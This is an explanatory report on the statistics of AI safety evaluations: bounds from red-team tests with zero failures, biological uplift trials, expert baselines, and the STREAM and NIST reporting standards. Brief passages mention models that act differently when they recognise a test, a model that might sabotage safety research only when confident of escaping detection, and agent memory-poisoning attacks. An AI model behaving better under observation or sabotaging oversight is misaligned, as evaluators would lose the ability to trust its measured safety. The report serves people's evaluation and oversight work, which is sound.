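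A result with no failures makes this problem harder, because nobody can estimate $\rho$ when every outcome is the same. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) reports an experiment on attacks that tamper with an AI agent's memory. Every outcome in one arm was zero, so the analysis there counted the nine test configurations instead of the individual trials. This gave an upper limit of 30%, or 42% after allowing for the configurations' unequal sizes. The preregistered target was 20%, which the paper acknowledges its design could never have met.

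### How far a clean result should change a belief

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) goes beyond the upper bound and asks how strongly a test with no failures favours one view of a model over another. The paper is a single-author preprint, posted in July, from APIsec Research Labs, a company's research group. Its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and easy to check.

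Kaur compares an elevated harm rate, $p_u$, with an acceptable one, $p_s$. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result at the elevated rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate:

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

The strength of the evidence from a test with no failures depends on the chance of passing at an unacceptable failure rate divided by the chance of passing at an acceptable one. A ratio of 1 is no evidence, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence for the acceptable rate. Suppose the unacceptable rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%. The chance of passing 520 prompts without a failure is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower, so the ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 44%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same test gives a ratio of 0.07,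 and the probability falls from 50% to 7%.

A test of 520 prompts is too small to show much about a harm this rare, even if the 0.1% failure rate is compared with zero instead of 0.05%. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts would have a 59% chance of passing the test with no failures, compared with 100% for a model that never fails, so the likelihood ratio is 0.59.

A developer needs 458 clean prompts to shift the odds tenfold towards the acceptable rate if the elevated rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1% and 46,049 if it is 0.01%, again taking the acceptable rate as half the elevated one. The size of the shift required depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Kaur's rule requires a hundredfold shift, which takes roughly twice as many prompts as a tenfold one.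 If the elevated rate is below about 1.4 harmful answers per 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not double the odds.

Kaur also argues, correctly, that for common harms a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. A model with a 1% harm rate would fail about five of the 520 prompts, so one failure would still favour the lower rate, though less strongly than none.

These limits apply to undirected testing, in which each prompt has only a small chance of exposing a dangerous model. A skilled attacker who adapts to the model's answers can learn far more. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign of such attacks succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by 9. If the campaign succeeded against 85% of acceptable models instead, a failure would multiply those odds by only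 1.5. A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the answers before it.

Other researchers are trying to measure rare harms without waiting for them to occur by chance. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then reweights them to estimate how often the original would give them. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues search for harmful continuations of a given prompt and add up their probabilities. This gives a guaranteed lower bound on the harm rate, which can prove that a danger exists but cannot rule one out.

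### Kaur's reporting template

Kaur proposes 22 fields for developers to complete for each model and harm category. The table's last column shows entries for an invented test of 520 fraud requests (52 groups of ten rewordings), with one answer per request and no failures.

| Field | What the developer reports | Invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Harm category | The harm and the threat it represents | Fraud by amateur scammers |
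| Elicitation procedure | Fixed prompts, adaptive campaign or other | Fixed prompts |
| Trial unit | What counts as one attempt | One prompt |
| Nominal sample size, n | Number of attempts | 520 |
| Event count, k | Number of failures, in the same unit | 0 |
| Generations per prompt, m | Answers collected for each prompt | 1 |
| Intra-cluster correlation, ρ | An estimate or an upper limit | 0.1, assumed |
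| Effective sample size | n/[1+(m−1)ρ] | 274, using groups of ten |
| Upper confidence bound | Exact bound from n and k | 0.57% |
| Clustering-adjusted bound | Bound from a statistical model of the groups | 0.82% |
| Minimum detectable effect | Smallest difference of interest, chosen beforehand | 1% against 0.5% |
| Observed power | Chance of detecting that difference between two models | 23%, ignoring the groups |
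| Evidentiary threshold, τ | Likelihood ratio required, with the costs and prior odds behind it | 0.1 |
| Elicitation rate at elevated risk, q₁ | How often the procedure exposes a model that has the capability | 1% |
| Elicitation rate at acceptable risk, q₀ | How often it produces harm from an acceptable model | 0.5% |
| Per-trial discrimination, κ | Evidence from one clean attempt, in bits | 0.007 |
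| Achieved likelihood ratio, Λ₀ | [(1−q₁)/(1−q₀)]ⁿ | 0.07 |
| Claim licensed | Strongest claim the design supports | Tenfold shift towards safety |
| Distributional coverage | Distance between the prompts and each kind of real use | Not measured |
| Semantic consistency, σ | Whether behaviour holds when requests change form | Not measured |
| Out-of-distribution gap | Success of attack types absent from the main test | Not measured |
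| Position relative to boundary | Whether the harm may be too rare for any feasible test | Probably not |

Reporting the first ten fields would take a developer little effort and would let readers calculate much of the rest. The elicitation rates are harder to obtain. Measuring q₁ requires a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect them. Estimating q₀ requires a model already known to be acceptable.

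The template also has two flaws. First, it defines $m$ as the number of answers per prompt, but the formula for effective sample size needs the group size. A developer that entered 1 would make no correction for the ten rewordings. Second, the likelihood ratio treats all 520 prompts as independent. Allowing for a correlation of 0.1 within groups reduces the tenfold shift in the invented example to about sixfold, which is below the threshold.

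Kaur reviewed nine public reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and attempts. No report described how related the attempts were. Kaur calls the review preliminary and does not explain how the nine reports were chosen or whether anyone else checked Kaur's reading of them. The reports date from 2023 to May 2025, so the review cannot show what developers report now.

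Anthropic's report on Claude 2, one of the nine, shows why it matters whether a rate counts prompts or answers. The model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%). But Anthropic had collected five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Users receive individual answers, and nobody can calculate the rate per answer from the published figures.

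### Missed failures and unrealistic tests

A count of zero also depends on how answers are scored. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a trial reports no side effects, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If an automated grader catches only half of all harmful answers, the bound for 520 clean prompts doubles to 1.15%. The count also depends on the definition of harm, and Kaur's calculations hold for only one fixed rule at a time. Anthropic's influence-operations test now counts partial help as harmful, so a model could score zero under a more lenient rule and fail under this one.

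The UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed cases (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). An AI grader flagged a small share of the transcripts, but people reviewed a subset of those and judged them all to be false alarms. Without confirmed cases, the grader was hard to tune, and it is unclear how much real sabotage it would miss.

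Even when every answer is scored correctly, a test bounds the harm rate only for prompts and settings like its own. With one prompt and one model, Nazeri and colleagues saw no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, though, and Kaur accepts that the benchmarks may resemble real attacks more closely. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

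Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In the institute's scenarios, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. Anthropic tried suppressing this awareness inside Claude Opus 4.6 and saw modest increases in some misaligned behaviour, including cooperation with misuse, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Souly and colleagues add that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident of escaping detection. Running more of the same scenarios would lower the calculated bound but would not make such a model more likely to show this behaviour.

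## How effect sizes are reported in uplift studies and model comparisons

Uplift studies can report a model's effect in several ways, and the choice can determine whether readers find the result alarming.

### Absolute, relative and standardised differences

Suppose novices write plans for a laboratory project and graders mark the plans out of 100. People with only the internet average 5 points, and people who also have a model average 10. There are three common measures of the effect. In the formulas, $\bar{x}_M$ is the average with the model, $\bar{x}_C$ is the average of the control group without it, and $s$ is the standard deviation of individual scores, which measures how much people within a group differ:

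$$\text{difference}=\bar{x}_M-\bar{x}_C\qquad \text{ratio}=\frac{\bar{x}_M}{\bar{x}_C}\qquad d=\frac{\bar{x}_M-\bar{x}_C}{s}$$

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | 10 − 5 | 5 points out of 100 |
| Ratio of scores | 10 / 5 | 2 times |
| Ratio of points missed | 90 / 95 | 5% fewer |
| Standardised difference, if $s$ is 20 | 5 / 20 | 0.25 |
| Standardised difference, if $s$ is 5 | 5 / 5 | 1.0 |

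If a model raises the average score from 5 to 10 out of 100, the result can accurately be described either as a five-point gain, as a developer might, or as a doubling, as a critic might. The standardised difference could be small (0.2, by a common convention) or large (0.8), depending on how much participants' scores vary.

The absolute difference is useful for judging risk because it can be converted into a number of events. If a model raises the chance of success from 1% to 2%, a thousand attempts produce ten more successes. If it raises the chance from 30% to 60%, they produce 300 more, although the ratio is the same. Applying a test's ratio to the real world when success there is much rarer assumes that the ratio stays the same. The standardised difference helps readers compare studies that used different scales, but is of little use for judging risk by itself. Readers can calculate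 all three if a report gives each group's average, standard deviation and size.

Developers can also report the difference between two models in absolute or relative terms. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives scores of 0.94 for that model and 0.91 for Claude Opus 4.6 on a long virology task, which is a gain of 0.03, or a third fewer points missed. On a similar task the scores were 0.81 and 0.79. Anthropic had set its line for notable capability at 0.80, so a gap of 0.02 put the models on opposite sides of it. The text gives no uncertainty interval for any of these scores. Anthropic also reports the highest score among several snapshots (versions saved during training). This is cautious, but the highest score tends to rise with the number of snapshots, so part of a gap between two models may come from how many versions the company tested.

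### A trial in a working laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless substitutes. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

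Before the trial began, the researchers registered one main outcome, completing all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). Four people with access to models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. The difference is −1.4 percentage points and the ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded. One more success in the model group would have raised the ratio to 0.99.

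Hong and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, a gain of 21.6 points or a ratio of 2.15. A standard method for comparing two proportions gives an interval of about −10 to +7 points for the difference, which excludes a 21.6-point gain, but the interval for the ratio includes 2.15. This happens because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected, so even a doubling would have involved only a handful of people. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable large numbers of such novices to finish the sequence, but weak evidence about whether the models doubled a small chance of success.

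Because completion rates were low, Hong and colleagues ran an unplanned analysis. They fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between people. They estimated that access to AI models would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one for the main outcome by coincidence.) The estimated probability that the true ratio is above 1 was 85.5%.

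If the statistical model is right, this makes an average uplift of more than 2.6 times per task unlikely, but the AI models may have made no difference or even hindered people slightly. Hong and colleagues got broadly consistent pooled estimates from several statistical models. But they chose the analysis after the main result proved uninformative, so the estimate of 1.42 needs confirmation in a new trial.

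A per-task estimate also doesn't measure the effect on a whole project. If a project had three independent steps and a model made each 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would be 2.9 times as likely to succeed. The trial found no sign of such compounding. For the core sequence, the Bayesian analysis estimated a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The clearest gain was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. That is a difference of 13.5 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.25. Some studies would instead report an odds ratio, which here is 1.79. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A reader who mistook the odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities would think the models had raised the chance of success by 79% instead of 25%. The two ratios are nearly equal when success is rare, as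 it was for the core sequence. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 for that sequence.

Later models or more skilled users could achieve more than these figures show. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

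### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

The dispute over how to read inconclusive uplift results predates this trial. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people from each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other 25 to use only the internet. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants had up to five hours to answer questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. Graders who did not know who had used the model scored the answers on scales from 1 to 10.

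Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and average completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" and that none of the differences was statistically significant.

The second conclusion depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI compared the groups on five measures (accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and self-rated difficulty) for each of five tasks, separately for experts and students, which makes 50 tests. At the usual 5% significance threshold, 50 tests of a model that gave no help would produce two or three false positives on average. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI doesn't state what number it divided by, but dividing by 50 would give a threshold of 0.1%.

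The correction makes real effects harder to detect. With 25 people per group, an uncorrected one-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference of about 0.7. With the correction, the difference would have to be about 1.1 for the same chance of detection. OpenAI says in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without a correction.

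Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that this footnote undermined the reassuring conclusion. In his view, the Bonferroni correction suits researchers who search many unrelated measures for any significant result, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. He called the experts' gain sizeable and noted that nine of the ten accuracy comparisons showed an increase. He added that groups of 25 were too small to rule out an effect.

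Marcus is right that one main question, chosen in advance, needs no correction for the secondary questions around it. But OpenAI doesn't say in its account that it chose one, and choosing total accuracy after seeing the results would bring back the problem the correction is meant to solve. Marcus's proposal, which uses a larger group of experts and a single test registered beforehand, avoids this.

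His other statistical arguments are weaker. The share of experts who scored at least 8 out of 10 rose on all five tasks, which he compares to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the group with GPT-4 happened to include stronger biologists, it would probably have led on most tasks. The same caution applies to Hong and colleagues' finding that the model group was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, since people had to complete the early steps to reach the later ones.

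Marcus also points out that four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the high score on the formulation task, compared with one of 25 without it. He describes this as four times the chance of success. The absolute difference is 12 percentage points, and a rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.5 to 33. A one-sided exact test gives a P value of 0.17. The result justifies a larger study but does not support a claim of fourfold uplift.

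Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that "at most a mild uplift" might overstate what OpenAI had found. The phrase sets an upper limit, so only the upper end of a confidence interval can support it. If the footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88, a significant one-sided test means that the 90% interval for that gain runs from above zero to below roughly 1.8. A gain near 1.8 on a ten-point scale would be hard to call mild.

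OpenAI had conceded much of this in the study. It wrote that the sample could reveal only very large effects, and that standard tests guard against false positives even though missing a danger may be worse than raising a false alarm. It also said nobody yet knew how large an effect would have to be to be meaningful. The critics' case is therefore strongest against the headline, where OpenAI expressed more confidence than in the discussion.

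Hong and colleagues handled multiple comparisons differently, naming one main outcome in advance and leaving the tests of four individual tasks uncorrected. They argued that each task involved a distinct skill. For cell culture, the one-sided P value was 0.059 among all participants and 0.025 among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. A Bonferroni correction for four tests would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125, and neither P value is below that. Restricting the analysis to regular attenders also weakens the protection of random assignment, because the people who stayed may differ between the groups.

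### Anthropic's acquisition trial

In May 2025, Anthropic reported the result of a trial of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 as a ratio and compared it with a stated threshold. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

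| Group | Average score | Difference from control | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 17 points | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 38 points | 2.53 |

Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk. It concluded that Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for stricter protections, known as ASL-3. Opus 4's ratio was also under 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out needing those protections and applied them as a precaution.

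The description of the trial includes no definition of the ± figures and no interval for the ratios. The table below shows rough 95% intervals under three possible meanings of ±, assuming nine people per group.

| Meaning of ± | Ratio for Sonnet 4 | Ratio for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of individual scores | 1.2 to 2.5 | 1.8 to 3.6 |
| 95% margin of error | 0.9 to 3.0 | 1.4 to 4.4 |
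| Standard error | 0.5 to 5.3 | 0.8 to 7.6 |

If the figures are standard deviations, the trial supports Anthropic's conclusion that Sonnet 4's uplift ratio was below 2.8. If they are 95% margins, the trial can't quite rule out a ratio above 2.8, and it can't rule out no uplift either. Anthropic's caution about Opus 4 was justified under all three meanings of the figures.

No model could have reached the upper threshold, a ratio of 5. The control group averaged 25%, so even a perfect score in the model group would have given a ratio of only 4. A ratio threshold makes sense only with an assumption about how well the control group will do. Anthropic offered an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, without defining the term. If it means the difference between the two averages, no model could have met that criterion either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

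The average score didn't measure whether a plan would work, so a low threshold would not have resolved the question. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, including those written with Opus 4. The score also depended on the grading scheme, so Deloitte regraded the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 results with its updated scheme and got a ratio of 1.53.

Despite these faults, the trial gave readers more to check than most developers provided. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compares seven companies and lists this trial but none from the other six.

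Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an earlier trial with eight participants in a real laboratory. The trial found no evidence of uplift, but all the participants did surprisingly well, including those without Claude. When the control group passes a test, there is almost no room for uplift, so a ratio near 1 would have been likely however helpful the model was.

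### Uplift in the 2026 reports

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic changed both the task and the measure. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Twelve used Mythos Preview, ten used Claude Opus 4.6, and a control group of six had only the internet. Graders counted the critical failures in each protocol, out of a possible 18. Any one of them would make the procedure fail. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group.

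The difference of 2.3 failures is a 35% reduction. Counted as failures avoided, the same difference is a 20% gain, from an average of 11.4 to 13.7 out of 18. What matters for risk is how many people produced a protocol with no critical failures, which neither percentage measures. Nobody did, but with no successes among 12 people, the true success rate for such biologists could still be as high as 22% (the exact one-sided 95% upper bound).

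Anthropic writes that protocols from the Mythos Preview group were "significantly better" than those from the control group. The text, which accompanies a chart, doesn't give the control group's average, the size of the difference or an interval. Anthropic also warns that conditions differed between trials. The groups with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 could spread their 16 hours over three days, while participants in an earlier trial of Claude Opus 4.5 had four days. The Opus 4.5 group averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the group with the newer Opus 4.6. It's unclear whether the newer model was less helpful, the extra day mattered or the two small groups simply differed.

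The threshold also changed. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the group with the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 failures. An absolute standard of quality is useful, but this is no longer a threshold for uplift, because it involves no comparison with the control group. Biologists working without any model would also have met it if they had averaged 1.7 failures.

Anthropic also used the word "uplift" for experts' opinions in two other exercises in the same report. In one, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and graders judged how much the model had helped. Anthropic describes no control group. In the other, more than a dozen specialists questioned the model and rated its uplift from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Such ratings can identify kinds of help that a scoring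 scheme misses, but they don't measure how the same work would have gone without the model.

The summaries of two later reports give verdicts without effect sizes. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but did not cross the company's threshold for novel weapons. In September, it concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 did not cross that threshold either. "Significantly" here means importantly, not statistically significantly, and the sentence doesn't specify whether the gain is 20% or tenfold.

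### Comparisons with experts

When a developer compares a model with experts, the effect size is the difference between two uncertain estimates. Suppose a model answers 62% of 200 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 55% to 69%, and ten experts average 70%. If the experts' 70% were exact, the developer could conclude that the model was below expert level.

But ten other experts would have had a different average. If individual experts' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of their average is 15/√10, or 4.7 points, compared with 3.4 for the model. The standard error of the gap is √(4.7² + 3.4²), or 5.9 points. The interval for the gap of −8 points is therefore −19 to +3, so the model could be as good as the average expert. Even with 2,000 questions, the interval would include zero, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only ten experts.

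Anthropic's reports on Claude 4 and Mythos Preview both use an expert average of 22.1% on a virology test as a fixed threshold, without an uncertainty interval. The missing interval matters little for Mythos Preview, which scored 57.4%, but it would matter for a model that scored near the threshold. A high percentile is harder to estimate than an average. On a test of RNA sequence design, Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with the 75th percentile of scores from 57 people. With a sample of that size, the true 75th percentile could plausibly lie between the sample's 64th and 86th percentiles. Anthropic's higher threshold on this test was the best human score, which tends to rise as more people take the test.

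Some comparisons count wins instead of averaging scores. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 questions about biological weapons and set the threshold at matching or beating experts on more than 80% of them. Opus 4 answered 17 better than the experts did, which Anthropic described as well below the threshold of concern. But a model exactly as good as the experts would win only about half of such comparisons, so winning 17 of 33 is consistent with expert-level knowledge. The 80% threshold required a model clearly better than the experts. Anthropic cautions that human grading made the scores on this test unreliable.

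### Thresholds stated before the test

OpenAI called a gain of 0.88 points mild and Marcus called it sizeable, and no further analysis of the data could settle who was right. A threshold effect size set before the test would have settled it, or at least shifted the argument to what the threshold should be, where weapons experts could contribute.

Such a threshold needs a measure, a number and a rule for handling uncertainty. A developer can show that a model is below a dangerous level of uplift only if the upper end of the interval is below the threshold, and that it is above that level only if the lower end is above the threshold. Any other result is inconclusive, and the developer should say beforehand what it will do in that case. Anthropic's 2025 thresholds of 2.8 and 5 left a range between them for doubtful cases, but the company compared them only with the estimated ratios, not with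 the intervals.

Setting the number in advance also makes later changes visible. Hong and colleagues disclosed that they lowered the amount of virus that counted as success after the trial ended, because participants had received too little material to reach the original target. They made the change before learning which participants had used models, so they couldn't have chosen it to favour a result.

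A developer that sets a threshold can still discount an awkward result. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run influence campaigns, and the model scored in the range the company associates with its second level of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models. Both reasons are sensible, but they concern the test's design, so a company could state before running the test whether a high score would count.

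The threshold also determines how many people a study needs. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 6.6% of the control group completed the core sequence, and the upper limit for the increase with models was about seven percentage points. The trial was therefore large enough to rule out a rise of ten points, but too small to rule out a doubling to 13.2%, which is a rise of 6.6 points. If models made no difference, a trial would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling.

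## What the voluntary reporting standards ask for

STREAM is more detailed than the other voluntary standards for reporting safety evaluations, but it covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks. Government institutes, an industry association and academic researchers have published broader guidance.

### How STREAM works

McCaslin and colleagues began with a checklist that one of them had written for analysing tests of weapons-related capabilities. Three of them extended it separately and merged their drafts. They then revised the merged draft after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They chose these experts for their experience with transparency standards, the design of chemical and biological tests, or research on misuse. To see whether different readers would apply the criteria the same way, they had five people use a near-final version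 to score two recent model reports, then clarified the wording.

The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and threat each test addresses, the scores that would show the capability is present or absent, and a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of items, the answer format, the source of the answer key, and how people or an AI model graded the answers |
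| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards, and the prompting and tools |
| Model performance | 3 | Scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores, or a reason for having none and another point of comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | Conclusions, what could have overturned them, predictions, time allowed for review, and disagreements |

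A test doesn't normally have to meet all 28 criteria, because some apply only to certain kinds of test. Three of the grading criteria apply only if people graded the answers, and three only if an AI model did. Three baseline criteria apply only to tests with a human baseline, and two only to tests without one. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline is exempt from those six grading criteria and the two for tests without a baseline, so it has to meet 20.

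Each criterion has a "minimum", which earns half a point, and a "full credit" level, which earns a whole point. For an answer key, the minimum is to describe how it was developed and who wrote it. For full credit, the developer must also state whether and how anyone checked its quality.

The information has to be in the model report itself. If a benchmark's original paper includes expert scores, a developer that uses the benchmark gets no credit for them unless it repeats them in its report. McCaslin and colleagues want outside readers to have all the evidence in one place.

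### Scores, uncertainty and sample size

Under the first criterion on model performance, the developer must at least present the summary statistics that best represent that performance. For full credit, it must give them in the text, a table or a clearly labelled graph, and briefly explain the choice. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and the maximum to usually be the most informative. They encourage developers to plot the full distribution of results but don't require it.

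To meet the minimum for the second criterion, 4(ii), the developer must report an appropriate measure of statistical uncertainty for those statistics, such as a confidence interval or a standard error. A confidence interval must come with its confidence level, for example 95%. For full credit, the developer must also report how many runs of the test the statistics represent and give the uncertainty in the text, a table or a clearly labelled graph.

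This leaves the choice of measure to the developer. It also doesn't require the developer to explain which kind of uncertainty an interval covers, and the paper's own example shows why that matters. An imaginary model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. A nearby example gives the same average with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. Twice the standard error (8.2 divided by the square root of ten) is 5.2 points, which is the distance from the average to each end of the interval, so the interval seems to describe only the variation between runs.

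If so, it leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Another example in the paper describes a test with 48 questions. If their difficulty for the model were spread evenly, as in Miller's calculations, the choice of questions alone would produce a margin of about eight points either side of the score, however many runs the developer averaged. A developer that copied the example could earn full credit with an interval that was correct for those particular questions but much too narrow for the model's general ability. Requiring developers to state whether the interval describes performance on those questions or general ability would solve the problem.

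Reviewers also have to decide what counts as "appropriate", since the criterion doesn't specifically exclude the zero-width interval that the usual formula gives for a score of 0% or 100%.

The rules on sample size are weaker. Developers must state the number of items in a test. If they used only part of a longer test, they must also state the original number and how they chose the subset to get full credit. McCaslin and colleagues explain that the number of items helps readers judge whether a test has enough statistical power. But developers don't have to justify the number or calculate the smallest difference the test could detect, so a report on a 33-question test satisfies the criterion if it states the number of questions.

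STREAM covers some of the uncertainty that a confidence interval misses. When people grade the answers, the developer must report how well they agreed, using a suitable statistic for full credit. When an AI model grades them, the developer must state whether anyone compared its grades with those of experts or another automated grader. In the paper's example, three experts regrade 192 of 1,920 answers, and their grades have a correlation of about 0.8 with the automated ones. This comparison is useful but incomplete, because an automated grader that marked every answer too generously could still rank the answers much as the experts do, and so have a high correlation with them.

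The third performance criterion is that developers report results under different conditions, such as with other tools or fewer safeguards. A developer that ran no such tests can still earn full credit by explaining why.

### Baselines and conclusions that could have been wrong

To meet the minimum for a human baseline, a developer has to report the number of participants, their qualifications and scores, and the time and resources they had. Full credit also requires the uncertainty of the human scores, how the developer recruited and motivated the participants, and how long they spent on a typical question. A developer that reports only an expert average of 22.1%, with no interval, can therefore earn at most half a point on the criterion for human scores.

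A developer without a human baseline must explain why. McCaslin and colleagues expect good reasons to be either that a human test would be too costly, illegal or dangerous, or that readers would learn nothing new from one because weaker models already score far above experts. The developer must also offer another comparison. A company whose model is behind the state of the art can compare it with a more capable one, and other developers can ask a panel of specialists which scores they would find worrying. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparisons with other models can have a ratcheting effect, in which each new model looks only slightly more capable than the last and readers lose sight of how dangerous the whole series has become.

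The criterion on falsification addresses the risk of developers changing their thresholds after the results come in. At a minimum, the developer must state what evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion about the model's risk. For full credit, it must also state whether it pre-registered that interpretation by publishing it or giving it to a credible third party in advance. Taken literally, the criterion gives full credit even for an honest "no", because STREAM sets standards for the report and not the test. But the "no" still tells readers that the developer might have chosen its threshold after seeing the scores.

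In the paper's example, a developer tells the UK and US government institutes before testing that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model raises novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. This threshold for an effect size appears only in the example, and none of the 28 criteria requires developers to set one in advance.

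Some of this information could help an attacker, so developers may leave sensitive details out of the public report without losing credit if they share them with an independent party, such as a government AI security institute. The report must confirm that they did so, and the independent party must provide an attestation, a statement about what it saw. Readers can't check the details themselves, but they know that someone outside the company has examined them.

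### NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations

NIST's draft AI 800-2, published in January 2026, applies to automated benchmarks on any subject. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary, and its main readers as technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI systems.

The last of the draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and advises evaluators not to treat benchmark scores as absolute measures. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) adds that the draft separates variation between attempts at the same question from variation between samples of questions. STREAM's criterion doesn't include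 this distinction. The comment also reports the draft's warning that prompt format and test conditions may affect results in ways the statistical analysis doesn't capture.

Evaluators should also consider releasing results for individual questions as well as averages, and the draft describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. They should qualify their claims, which according to Smith means not generalising beyond what the benchmark was meant to measure.

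The comment comes from researchers who had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. They made more than 500 benchmark runs and measured reliability in twelve ways. They mainly recommend that NIST make reliability a theme of the whole document. By reliability they mean that an agent behaves consistently, copes with changed conditions, can tell when it is likely to fail, and does little harm when it does. They also object that the draft treats the number of attempts per question as an optional setting, to be chosen by weighing cost against uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they ran each task five times themselves.

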